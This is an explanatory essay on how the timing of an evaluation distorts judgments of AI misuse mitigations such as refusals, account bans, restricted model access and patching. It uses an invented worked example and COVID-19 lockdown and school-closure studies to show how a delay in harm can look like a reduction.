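# Judging AI safety measures at a fixed date or over their full horizon

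## What is being compared, and when

A misuse mitigation is a measure meant to reduce the harm people do by using AI systems maliciously, such as to run frauds or break into computer networks. Developers refuse requests, ban accounts and limit who may use their strongest models. Software vendors and network defenders fix weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Evaluators inside and outside these companies try to estimate how much harm each measure prevents. This is difficult partly because a measure can prevent a harm or only delay it, and the records may look the same in both cases for the first months or years.

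Suppose an evaluator has one year of incident data for comparing two mitigations. One restricts access to an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the other pays for defenders to fix such flaws. Which mitigation is better depends partly on what happens after the year ends, which the data don't cover. Adding up the harm that occurred under each during the year and recommending the one with the lower total could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

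### Four kinds of mitigation

A refusal acts on a single request. Developers can train the model itself to decline harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this "refusal training". Developers can also put a filter around the model, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for signs of misuse, and if someone asks Fable 5 for help exploiting a software flaw, a less capable model answers instead.

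An account ban acts on a user. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. Those last steps matter because a ban has a narrow effect. Anthropic bans accounts to cut off access to Claude, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page, but a banned user can still turn to other models.

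Restricted access sorts users before they send any request. In November 2026, Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

Defensive measures change an AI system's potential targets rather than the system itself. The clearest example is patching, in which a vendor learns of a flaw in its program and ships a corrected version, which users then install. This work is urgent because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, as Uren (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance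 of five English-speaking countries. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use the word differently in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They list "vulnerability patching" among a developer's safeguards, meaning repairs to the AI system's own defences after someone has found a way round them.

Preventing harm and deferring it overlap in practice. Anthropic reports that the restricted Mythos-class models have already helped defenders secure critical software, so a single access policy can both keep a capability from attackers and speed up patching. This makes it hard to predict whether a given policy will prevent harm or defer it.

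### Two curves and the gap between them

Anyone who claims that a measure reduced harm is comparing what happened with the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the measure. Because the baseline did not take place, evaluators have to estimate it, often from a group of people or a period of time that the measure did not affect. The UK government's *Test and Learn* guidance describes such a group as a proxy for what would have happened without the policy.

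*Cumulative harm* is the total harm from the start of the comparison to a given date, measured in a unit the evaluator chooses, such as money lost or deaths. Plotted over time, it is a curve that starts at zero and never falls, because a month without harm does not undo earlier harm. The curve is steep when harm is occurring quickly and flat when none is occurring.

The baseline and the mitigation each have one of these curves, and both curves start from the same point. If the mitigation reduces harm at all early on, its curve soon runs below the baseline curve. A *snapshot* compares cumulative harm at one fixed calendar date. On the graph, the vertical distance between the curves at that date shows how much less harm has accumulated under the mitigation.

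How the gap changes afterwards depends on why the harm is missing. Suppose the access restriction keeps a capable model away from criminals until somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download, run and modify. The original developer's monitoring and bans then no longer help because, as AISI points out, both require control over access to the model. If the criminals now carry out the intrusions they would have carried out earlier, the mitigation's curve rises faster than the baseline curve and catches up with it. The missing harm was *postponed harm*, which is absent at the snapshot but occurs before the measure's effects end. If defenders instead used the interval to fix the flaws, and the criminals found much less to exploit once they got their model, part of the gap never closes. That part is *avoided harm*, which would have occurred under the baseline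 but never occurs under the measure.

Postponed harm need not fall on the same victims. A scam network that loses its accounts in March and is back at work by September will probably write to different people, and no investigator could match each September victim to a March victim who escaped. Because the definition concerns totals, a ban has postponed the harm if the network defrauds as many people of as much money as it would have without the ban, even if the March targets were spared. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) records repeat offending by an influence operation of likely Russian origin, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other AI models. Such a case shows that bans are not always final, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the harm a typical ban merely postpones.

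The *full horizon* is the period until the measure no longer changes how much harm occurs. On the graph, it ends where the two curves become parallel and stay parallel, because any further harm occurs at the same pace as it would have without the measure. Cumulative harm at that point is the *final total*. The full horizon depends on how long the effect lasts, which can be much longer or shorter than the measure itself. For example, a ban may remain in force for years after the banned person has found another model, while a patch that took a week to distribute may keep blocking attacks for as long as anyone runs the software.

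The difference in harm with and without a measure at a fixed date includes both harm that was only postponed and harm that was prevented and would otherwise have happened by then. The size of the difference doesn't show how much of each it includes. It can also understate the measure's eventual benefit. A patching programme that spends most of its first year finding flaws and persuading people to install the fixes may have prevented little harm by twelve months and a good deal by thirty.

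### Three questions that one number can blur

A headline such as "harm down by a third" could refer to the harm that has occurred so far, the rate at which it is occurring now, or the total that will eventually occur. On the graph, the first is the height of the curve at the snapshot, and the second is its slope at that point. The third is the curve's final height, which can't be read from the graph until the curve is complete.

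The answers can conflict. Suppose the evaluator's year ends just after the access restriction has stopped working. Cumulative harm under the restriction is still well below the baseline, because little harm occurred for most of the year. The current pace of harm is above the baseline, because attackers are catching up. The final total may be the same as the baseline's. A reader who learns only that the restriction had "the lowest harm of any measure this year" has learned something true, but will very likely draw the wrong conclusion about the current pace and the final total. Yearly figures make this mistake easy, because a figure for one year is both the total for that year and the average pace over it.

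Different people need to know different things about harm. An office that compensates fraud victims needs the total so far, while an incident-response team needs the rate at which harm is occurring. A developer deciding whether to keep a model in service also needs something close to the rate, and Clymer and colleagues sketch a safety case for that decision. They suggest expected deaths per year or financial damage as possible measures of harm. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing the safeguards after release, because safeguards can weaken as more adversaries attack them, and tries to bound the risk one month ahead to leave time to respond. This is a sensible way to run a deployed system, but it doesn't show whether the attempts that the safeguards discouraged this year will happen next year by some other route. Anyone choosing between an access restriction and a patching programme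 needs to find that out.

### Why reports use fixed dates

Many of the decisions that evaluations inform have dates attached, and those dates stay the same even if a mitigation has not yet had its full effect. One example is the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code calls for a full risk management process whenever a developer makes a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer must submit a safety and security report before release and update it as risks evolve. The law firm BCLP summarises the code as also requiring a risk assessment at least every 12 months.

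Similarly, an official who must renew or cancel a programme's budget in the spring cannot use a finding that arrives in the autumn. The UK government's central guidance on evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), has a section on aligning evaluation with business planning.

The data also cover fixed periods. Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures by half-year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its separate study of attackers' techniques drew on accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. An evaluator who relies on such records is limited by their cut-off dates.

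There are also reasons to report early. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November. An evaluator who waited three years for the last effects to appear might judge the safeguards correctly, but only after every developer had stopped using them. And a common date is fair in one respect, because each mitigation has had the same amount of time to work or fail.

The habit is reasonable, but the date of the snapshot has no connection with when a measure's effect runs out. If the effect has already run out, the gap between the curves has settled and the snapshot gives the right answer. If it has not, the snapshot counts all the harm the measure is still holding back as permanently prevented. Two measures can hold back different amounts of harm on that date, so the one with the lower total at the snapshot can have the higher final total. The horizon error is treating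 a snapshot as a comparison of final totals. It is not limited to AI, and *Counting the costs of COVID-19* (2020) made a related objection to an analysis of lockdowns that used a fixed 13-week period.

### Wrong baselines and wrong measures of harm

An evaluator who follows both mitigations to the end of the full horizon can still get the wrong answer by using the wrong baseline. The method of Clymer and colleagues involves three levels of risk: with the AI assistant not deployed, with it deployed without safeguards, and with it deployed with safeguards. They want to know whether deployment is acceptable, so they compare the safeguarded assistant with no assistant. Measuring what the safeguards achieve requires comparing the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one. If an evaluator used "no assistant" as the baseline for that measurement, even excellent safeguards would never seem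 to reduce harm, because at best they would bring the added risk down to zero.

More than one baseline can be defensible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI tested the biological capabilities of its open-weight model gpt-oss and compared them with those of existing open-weight models. One of these already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new capability relevant to biological risk. If the baseline had been a world with no such models, the same test results would have supported a larger estimate of the added capability. Neither comparison involves a mistake about time, and waiting another five years would not settle which one a policymaker should use.

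Evaluators can also count the wrong thing, such as enforcement instead of harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned decisions. A rise in bans could reflect more misuse, better detection, or one persistent group opening accounts in bulk. Some bans may involve no harm, since one of the rules Anthropic enforces concerns the regions where it offers its products. Harm is much harder to measure. After investigating the Cambodian network, OpenAI said the scammers might have interacted with hundreds of targets, but it did not know the total losses and could not verify the scammers' own talk of victims losing thousands of dollars.

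Adding up published cases cannot fill that gap. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it had found, and are not typical. The study of attackers' techniques covers a subset of 832 accounts that Anthropic selected because it had enough detail on them. Both are useful for learning how attackers work, but adding up their cases would give the wrong total for harm in the period, whatever date the evaluator chose.

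Waiting longer corrects only the horizon error. As the record lengthens, it comes to include postponed harm, and the gap between the curves settles, but a count of bans still measures only bans in year five. Late reporting complicates this a little, because a snapshot also misses harm that has occurred but hasn't yet been reported. The curve is then too low, and the evaluator needs a better estimate of past harm before making any forecast.

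## Why a delay looks like a reduction at a fixed date

Suppose an access restriction holds every attacker back by exactly six months, and each of them then does what they would have done anyway. The restriction prevents nothing. Its curve of cumulative harm has the same shape as the baseline curve but lies six months further to the right. If H₀(t) is cumulative harm under the baseline t months after the start, and d is the length of the delay, then cumulative harm under the restriction is

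H₁(t) = H₀(t − d)

At any date t, the gap between the two curves is therefore

H₀(t) − H₀(t − d)

For a delay of d months, the gap equals the baseline harm in the last d months before the snapshot. With a six-month delay and a snapshot at month 24, that is the baseline harm from months 18 to 24. The gap is positive if any harm occurred in that period, so a pure delay looks beneficial for as long as harm continues. Six months after the last baseline incident, the gap is zero.

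The gap closes only because the harm eventually runs out. If fraudsters would commit 20 frauds a month indefinitely, a six-month delay leaves a permanent gap of 120 frauds, which count as avoided harm because the fraudsters never make up for the lost months. Harm runs out when it depends on a limited stock, such as the computers that still have a particular flaw. The example below is of this kind.

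Demographers see the same effect in birth rates. When each generation of women has children later than the last, the yearly birth rate falls for a while, even if each woman ends up with as many children as her mother had.

### How large a reduction a delay can imitate

While a new kind of misuse is spreading, harm may grow by a roughly constant percentage each month. If cumulative harm doubles every D months, a curve that runs d months behind the baseline is d/D doublings behind it. Its height is then 2^(−d/D) times the baseline's, and the apparent reduction is

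1 − 2^(−d/D)

A delay of one doubling time looks like a 50% reduction, and a delay of two doubling times looks like a 75% reduction. Until growth slows, a pure delay produces the same apparent reduction whatever the date of the snapshot. An evaluator who repeats the comparison every quarter and gets 75% each time may therefore mistake the steady result for evidence of a lasting effect.

Published figures on AI misuse suggest realistic doubling times. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. At that rate, a six-month delay would look like a reduction of about 29%. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks involving AI, lists 112 attacks up to the end of 2025 and 289 up to 17 November 2026. This implies a doubling time of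 just under eight months, so the same delay would look like a 42% reduction. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports slower growth in the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If that growth were steady, the doubling time would be about 19 months and the delay would look like a 20% reduction.

These records track different things. The AI Incident Database covers much more than misuse, and published reports of attacks have grown partly because attacks are getting more attention. But the imagined safety measure is the same in all three cases, so the spread from 20% to 42% comes entirely from the different growth rates. An evaluator who compares percentage reductions across two kinds of misuse could easily mistake faster growth in one for a better safeguard.

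The formula matches simulations of England's first wave of COVID-19. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* that confirmed cases at first grew 1.21-fold a day, doubling about every 3.6 days. They then simulated the government introducing the same restrictions one or two weeks earlier. Restrictions introduced a week earlier take hold when the epidemic has had a week less to grow, so the formula predicts 74% fewer cases for one week and 93% fewer for two. The simulations gave the same reductions by 1 June 2020.

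The agreement is not very surprising, since Arnold and colleagues modelled exponential growth directly, but it does show that a short shift in time can produce a very large percentage reduction. Their simulation counted cases only up to 1 June, so the 74% figure doesn't show how many of the missing cases would have occurred later.

### An invented example with three measures

The following example is invented. Under the baseline, the cumulative number of incidents after t months is

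H₀(t) = 1000 / (1 + 2^(−(t − 24)/3))

This is an S-shaped curve. At first the number of incidents doubles about every three months. Incidents are most frequent at month 24, by which time half of them have occurred, and then they become rarer as attackers run out of targets. The total approaches 1,000. (The formula gives about four incidents at month 0 instead of none, which is too few to matter.)

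Three measures are available:

- Measure A, an access restriction, delays all harm by six months and prevents none of it. Its curve is H₀(t − 6).
- Measure B prevents 30% of incidents throughout, without changing the timing of the rest. Its curve is 0.7 × H₀(t).
- Measure C brings harm forward by three months but cuts the total by 40%. Its curve is 0.6 × H₀(t + 3).

Early disclosure of software flaws could work like measure C. Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look before everyone has a fix, but it also makes vendors and users repair it sooner. Security economists have long studied this trade-off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu that derives the delay between discovery and public disclosure that is best for society as a whole.

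Cumulative incidents under the baseline and the three measures are as follows.

| Date | Baseline | A: delays by 6 months | B: prevents 30% | C: 3 months earlier, 40% fewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Month 12 | 59 | 15 | 41 | 67 |
| Month 24 | 500 | 200 | 350 | 400 |
| Month 36 | 941 | 800 | 659 | 582 |
| Final total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 600 |

At month 12, A seems to have cut harm by 74%, close to the 75% that the formula gives for a delay of two doubling times. B has cut it by 30%, and C seems to have increased it by 13%. An official with only these figures would probably extend A and cancel C. But A will never prevent an incident, while C will eventually prevent 400. C's excess over the baseline is also small, peaking at about nine incidents around month 14.

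B's figure is correct at every date, but at month 12 the evaluator can't tell this from the totals. While harm is doubling every three months, a delay of about a month and a half would also look like a 30% reduction.

### When the ranking changes

Two measures swap rank on the date when their curves cross. For C and the baseline, with x = 2^(−(t − 24)/3), this happens when 600/(1 + x/2) = 1000/(1 + x), which gives x = 4 and t = 18. C has therefore caused more harm than doing nothing until month 18, and less from then on. By the same method, C's curve passes below B's at about month 28 and below A's at about month 31, and B's passes below A's at about month 32.

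The order from least to most harm is A, B, C until month 28 and C, B, A from month 32. An evaluator reporting at month 27 and another reporting at month 33 could therefore make opposite recommendations about the same events without either making an arithmetic error.

A similar reversal appears in an epidemic model. In *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology*, Evain and Loeb (2023) simulated two temporary sets of restrictions. One lasted six weeks and lowered the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to 0.7. The other lasted four weeks and lowered it only to 0.8, but was better timed. At week 26 the longer, stricter restrictions seemed preferable, but in the long run fewer people caught the disease under the shorter, milder ones.

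This happens in that model because temporary restrictions can end while most people are still susceptible, and the epidemic then resumes. Evain and Loeb compare the effect of an early, intensive intervention on deaths to a free loan, which helps in the short term but has to be repaid. They use it to explain why studies that stop at a fixed date tend to favour early intervention, while studies with a longer horizon can find the opposite.

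In the model, which is deliberately simple, people can catch the disease only once, and no vaccine or new drug ever arrives. If a vaccine were on the way, a delay could save many of the people whose infections it postponed, so the model can't be used to judge whether any particular lockdown came too early. It does show how a crossing can arise from the way a harm spreads, without anyone choosing curves to produce it.

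The absolute size of A's apparent benefit also depends on the date. The gap between A and the baseline is 43 incidents at month 12 and 300 at month 24. It peaks at 333 in month 27 and falls to 141 by month 36. It peaks then because the gap equals the baseline harm of the previous six months, and months 21 to 27 are the six months with the most harm. Officials may well ask for an evaluation when incidents are most frequent, which is when a delay appears to prevent the most incidents.

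Real restrictions delay some people longer than others. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers who lack access to a model obtain an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. The gap between their capability under the restriction and what they would have had with immediate release therefore shrinks exponentially over time. At the illustrative rate Commey uses, the average wait is a little over a year, and about 39% of the gap remains after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. The choice of horizon therefore changes the estimated effect even when the delay has no fixed end. These percentages describe attackers' capability, though, and cumulative harm also depends on how they use it.

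### Why a precise estimate can still give the wrong order

More data at month 24 would not correct the evaluator's mistake. By then there have been 200 incidents under A and 350 under B. If incidents occur independently, the difference of 150 is more than six times its standard error of about 23, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the difference is still the wrong basis for choosing A, because B's final total is 300 incidents lower.

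A standard error or confidence interval describes how far an estimate might lie from the quantity the evaluator set out to estimate. For a snapshot, that quantity is the difference in harm up to the chosen date. Clinical statisticians build the date into the definition of a treatment's effect. *tteICE* (2026), which presents a software package for analysing clinical trials, defines that effect as a difference in the probability that an event occurs between time 0 and time t. Each choice of t gives a different quantity, so a large trial can estimate the effect at one year very precisely while containing no information about the effect at five years.

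For example, locking down a week earlier in England could have reduced deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600, according to *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model gives a 95% probability that the second figure lies between 15,900 and 38,400 (the 95% credible interval). The study also notes that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, though earlier autumn measures could have prevented this. The interval covers only deaths up to 1 July, so it does not include deaths in a second wave.

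The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* considered an earlier lockdown, and its chair's statement also referred to deaths in the first wave up to 1 July 2020. Stating the date is good practice, because repeating the number without it, as lives saved by an earlier lockdown, can mislead readers.

Combining all the follow-up into one figure can also hide a change over time. Medical researchers often report a single hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups. *Standardised survival probabilities* warns that this ratio can be very misleading if a treatment's effect changes during follow-up, and suggests that differences at fixed times can be more informative. This is a reason to report a misuse mitigation's effect at several dates. Most readers would notice a delay if they saw A's apparent reductions of 74%, 60% and 15% at months 12, 24 and 36 together, but not if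 they saw only one of them.

### When a snapshot ranks measures correctly

A snapshot ranks measures correctly if none of them changes the timing of harm, because each curve is then a constant fraction of the baseline. B doesn't change the timing. If A and C didn't either, but still had the same effects on the total, the month-12 figures for A, B and C would be 59, 41 and 35, which matches the final order. Measures that all shift harm in time by the same amount and otherwise reduce it by constant fractions can also be safely compared with each other, but a shared delay still makes each of them look too good against the baseline.

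Few real measures meet this condition exactly. A patching programme that takes effect slowly could rank below a weaker measure that works at full strength from the first day if both are judged at an early date.

A snapshot also works if harm has ended under the baseline and under every measure. Harm having nearly ended under the baseline is not enough. At month 36, 94% of the baseline's incidents have occurred but only 80% of A's, so A still appears to have reduced harm by 15%. By month 48, the totals for the baseline, A, B and C are 996, 985, 697 and 599, and a snapshot is close to the truth. The order was already right from month 32, but an evaluator at that point could not have been sure without knowing the rest of the curves. Deciding when harm has ended is part of choosing the horizon.

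The choice of date doesn't affect how two measures rank if one's curve lies below the other's at every date up to and including the end. For example, B's total is lower than the baseline's throughout. A long record of lower harm doesn't establish this condition, since A's curve was below B's for more than two and a half years before they crossed.

An evaluator who relies on this condition before the end needs a reason to expect that the curves won't cross. Sometimes there is one in the design of the measures. If one option is request filters and the other is the same filters plus a patching programme, the second will probably have less harm at most dates. The evaluator should still check whether the patching programme reveals flaws to attackers early, since that could make the second option's curve start higher, as C's does.

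### Three shapes of the gap

If the records allow it, evaluators can plot the gap over time, calculated as the baseline's total minus the measure's total. In the invented example, the gaps are as follows.

| Date | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Month 12 | 43 | 18 | −8 |
| Month 24 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Month 36 | 141 | 282 | 359 |
| Month 48 | 11 | 299 | 397 |
| End | 0 | 300 | 400 |

A's gap rises and then falls to zero, because A postpones harm without preventing any. The gap begins to shrink at month 27, when incidents become more frequent under A than under the baseline. This is the start of A's rebound, the period in which the postponed harm arrives.

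The same pattern appears in medical statistics. *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) simulated 10,000 people and tracked the direct effect of a treatment on their risk of an event. The effect peaked at time 3 and then declined towards zero, as nearly everyone in both groups eventually had the event. But the effect kept increasing when measured as time without the event. A treatment can therefore give people more time before an event without changing how many of them eventually have it. When the event is an act of AI misuse, the value of that extra time is a separate question from how much harm the safety measure avoids.

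**The gap levels off above zero.** B's gap climbs to 300 and stays there, because B avoided those incidents altogether. Cancer researchers look for a similar levelling off when they ask whether a treatment cures patients or only slows the disease. *Is there a subgroup of long-term evolution among patients with advanced lung cancer?* explains that the relative survival curve for many cancers levels off some years after diagnosis. From then on, the surviving patients die at nearly the same rate as the general population.

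A plateau is good evidence only if it lasts. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* says that a long and consistent plateau could indicate a cured group, provided that follow-up is long enough. Measure A's gap stays between 318 and 333 incidents from month 25 to month 29, so an evaluator who saw only those four months could reasonably call it stable, although all of it is about to disappear. One warning sign is that incidents are then still occurring at close to their maximum rate, whereas B's gap levels off only when incidents have almost stopped.

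**The gap changes sign.** C's gap is negative until month 18 and positive afterwards, because an early increase in harm is followed by a larger reduction. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a version of measure A delays harm by six months, but organisations neglect their defences during the quiet period, so total harm ends up 10% higher than the baseline. The gap would be 280 incidents at month 24, stay positive until about month 39, then turn negative and end at −100.

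A real measure can both delay harm and prevent some of it. If A delayed harm by six months and also prevented 10% of it, the gap would rise to more than 360 incidents and then fall to 100. The evaluator might see the gap falling and conclude that the whole benefit was temporary, even though A would permanently prevent 100 incidents.

The horizontal distance between the curves can help separate delay from prevention. *“Time Saved” Calculations to Improve Decision-Making in Progressive Disease Studies* (Dickson, Haaland and colleagues, 2024) uses this distance to interpret trials of treatments for Alzheimer's disease. The time saved is how much earlier the comparison group reached the treated group's current level of decline. In one 18-month trial, a difference of 3.8 points on a combined scale of thinking and daily functioning corresponded to 11 months saved, with a 95% confidence interval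 from about 2 to 20 months.

In the invented example, the method gives a horizontal distance of six months for A at every date. For B, the distance is 1.6 months at month 12, 2.7 at month 24, 9 at month 36 and 20 at month 48, because B's total never reaches levels that the baseline passed long ago. A pure delay produces a constant distance, so one that keeps growing suggests prevention or a delay that is getting longer. In the first year, however, B's distance is short and changes slowly, so an evaluator would have trouble telling it from a delay of a month or two.

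## Results that changed with longer follow-up

The invented example gave the final total for each measure. Evaluators of real measures have to wait for the final totals or forecast them, and in several well-studied cases doing so changed the verdict. The cases below concern COVID-19 restrictions, a malaria vaccine and a subsidy for new cars. None of the reversals came from a mistake in the early figures.

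### The dispute over early lockdowns

France went into national lockdown on 17 March 2020. In *Memory is key in capturing COVID-19 epidemiological dynamics*, Sofonea, Reyné and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to French hospital data. They estimated that starting a week earlier would have meant about 13,300 fewer hospital deaths by the end of the lockdown on 11 May, and starting a week later about 52,800 more. The second number is about four times the first, as expected from one-week shifts when deaths grow roughly fourfold a week.

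In Evain and Loeb's simulations, the restrictions swapped rank some time after week 26. They cite an earlier version of this French study as an example of judging a measure at a fixed date. Other modellers, including the Imperial College London team whose simulations informed the UK government in March 2020, had looked further ahead and reached less favourable conclusions about early, strong restrictions. Evain and Loeb argue that the two sets of results are compatible because they cover periods that end on different dates.

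The French count of lives saved stopped early in the epidemic. Sofonea and colleagues estimated that only about 2.4% of the population had become immune through infection by 11 May, and that each case initially infected about three other people. At that rate, an epidemic without restrictions keeps growing until about two-thirds of the population is immune. Almost all the infections that could happen were therefore still to come, and the 13,300 lives would have stayed saved only if something prevented those infections or made them less deadly.

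### Telling a delay from an improvement

Evain and Loeb use a version of the SIR model, the standard simple model of an epidemic. It divides the population into three shares: s, the people who can still catch the disease; i, those who have it now; and r, those who have had it and can't catch it again. The shares change according to three equations:

s′ = −βsi

i′ = βsi − μi

r′ = μi

The term βsi is the rate of new infections, which is high when many infected people meet many susceptible ones, and μi is the rate at which people recover. Without restrictions, the initial reproduction number is R₀ = β/μ. Restrictions temporarily lower β, which reduces the reproduction number to R₁.

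Infections grow as long as R₀s, the basic reproduction number times the susceptible share of the population, is above 1. If R₀ is 2.4, infections start to fall once 58% of the population has had the disease. But many people are still infected at that point and go on infecting others, so the epidemic doesn't stop until about 88% have had it. Evain and Loeb compare this to a cyclist who rolls past the bottom of a valley. Well-timed temporary restrictions could prevent those extra 30 percentage points, but they can't hold the final total below 58%, because the epidemic would start growing again when they ended.

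To find out how much of the overshoot a measure removes, Evain and Loeb define a quantity they call the energy of the epidemic:

h = R₀ − 1 − ln(R₀s) − R₀r

Without restrictions, h stays constant while s and r change. Two epidemics with the same h will end with the same share of people infected, even if one has had many more cases so far, and a higher h means a larger final total. Restrictions therefore improve the final outcome only by lowering h. While they are in force,

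dh/dt = (R₁ − R₀)i(t)

where time is measured in average infectious periods. The strength of the restrictions, R₀ − R₁, is multiplied by the share of people who currently have the disease. If that share is close to zero, h hardly moves, however strict the restrictions are.

Suppose R₀ is 2.4 and restrictions lower the reproduction number to 0.8 for one infectious period, when 0.1% of people have the disease. At the end of the period, about 80% fewer people are infected than would have been without restrictions. But h has fallen by only about 0.0016, from about 0.52. In a city of a million people, this lowers the eventual number of infections by about 270, out of almost 880,000. Almost the entire effect is to delay the epidemic by slightly more than one infectious period. If the same restrictions came when 10% of people had the disease, and that share stayed roughly constant, h would fall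 by 0.16 and the city would eventually have about 33,000 fewer infections.

This explains why the six-week restrictions in Evain and Loeb's example did worse in the end than the milder four-week ones. The six-week restrictions were longer and stricter, so they can only have lowered h by less if they came when fewer people had the disease. In another of their simulations, keeping restrictions for 60 weeks instead of 20 delayed the rebound but barely changed the final total.

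The formula implies that a short intervention does most good when infections are near their peak, an uncomfortable conclusion that Evain and Loeb accept. They propose that governments consider waiting until infections begin to fall by themselves and then imposing strict restrictions. That would minimise infections in their model, but the model doesn't include deaths, and the risk of dying can depend on how many people are ill at once. Sofonea and colleagues estimated that a one-week delay to the French lockdown would have raised the peak number of intensive care patients above 32,000, when the country had about 5,000 beds. Spreading the same infections over a longer period could save lives by keeping hospitals within their capacity. Evain and Loeb treat hospital limits as a separate problem and leave politicians to consider the other harms to society.

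How often early gains disappeared like this in 2020 depends on what governments did after the first restrictions ended and on when vaccines arrived. A dispute over school closures raised both questions.

### School closures in the Imperial College model

In March 2020, the Imperial College team published Report 9, a set of simulations that became closely associated with the UK's decision to lock down. The model follows about 70 million simulated people through homes, schools and workplaces. A few months later, in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran it using a rewritten version of its code. They wanted to know why one table in Report 9 showed that closing schools would increase total deaths.

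The manuscript *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* simulates 800 days from 1 January 2020 and gives deaths at the end of the first wave and over the whole simulation. The main restrictions last 91 days, and some last 30 days longer. The following figures are for restrictions that start early, after 100 people across the UK have needed intensive care. All four policies include isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their households.

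| Additional restrictions | Deaths in first wave | Total deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 252,000 | 355,000 |
| Social distancing for over-70s | 177,000 | 262,000 |
| Social distancing for over-70s, schools closed | 75,000 | 357,000 |
| Social distancing for everyone | 21,000 | 440,000 |

In the simulation, the policy with the fewest deaths in the first wave had the most deaths in total. Distancing only the over-70s had middling results at first but led to the fewest total deaths. Adding school closures to that policy cut first-wave deaths by more than half but raised total deaths by 95,000, far more than the variation of about 5% between runs.

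School closures still lowered the peak number of intensive care patients, as many officials wanted, from 62,000 to 51,000. During the first wave, the peak was only 33,000. An evaluation based on hospital demand would have favoured closing schools, even if it included the later waves.

The extra deaths occurred in this simulation because most of the postponed infections still happened, and more of them were in people likely to die. With schools open, the disease spread in a single wave, mostly among younger people, while the over-70s were keeping their distance. With schools closed, far fewer young people became immune in that period, so a second wave spread among them when schools reopened. A third and deadlier wave reached older people when they stopped distancing, because many more people were still infectious by then.

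The findings made headlines, and other epidemiologists objected to how newspapers might use them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh called the scenario "probably unrealistic" because governments were already reimposing restrictions in response to the second wave. Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick pointed out that every simulation assumed three months of restrictions followed by none. He said the simulations actually showed that a short, intense lockdown leads to a large second wave if nobody tries to control it.

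Richard James, a retired family doctor, made the same point in The BMJ's correspondence about the study. In reply, Rice and colleagues agreed that the point was important. They said they had aimed to reconstruct what policymakers could have learned from the model in March 2020, and that they couldn't have anticipated vaccines, new variants or people tiring of lockdowns.

The model also left out vaccines, and the two omissions reinforce each other. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020, less than halfway through the 800 simulated days. If the government had lifted all restrictions in the summer and never brought them back, much of the second wave would probably have come before many people were vaccinated. But the government did bring restrictions back, which delayed many infections until after people had been vaccinated, when infection was much less likely to kill them.

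An 800-day simulation can follow the epidemic through its later waves and still get the final total wrong, because it can include the postponed deaths only by assuming what governments, scientists and the virus will do in the meantime. In March 2020 nobody knew whether or when a vaccine would arrive. Separate totals for an early vaccine, a late vaccine and no vaccine would have been more useful to a government than a single figure.

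### What happened by the end of 2022

With more of the pandemic over, researchers could use the restrictions, variants and vaccination campaigns that actually occurred. In *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025) did this for 74 countries from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022. For each country, they fitted a model to reported deaths and, where available, antibody surveys. The model accounted for age, vaccination, people's movements and the main variants. They then ran it again with schools open throughout and compared the two runs.

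In the median estimates, school closures reduced deaths in 65 countries and increased them in 9, with effects ranging from a 73% reduction in Thailand to a 7% increase in the UK. The 95% credible interval lay entirely on the side of fewer deaths in only 20 countries, and for most countries even the direction of the effect was uncertain. The count of 65 to 9 is good evidence that closures usually helped, though it is weak evidence about most of the individual countries.

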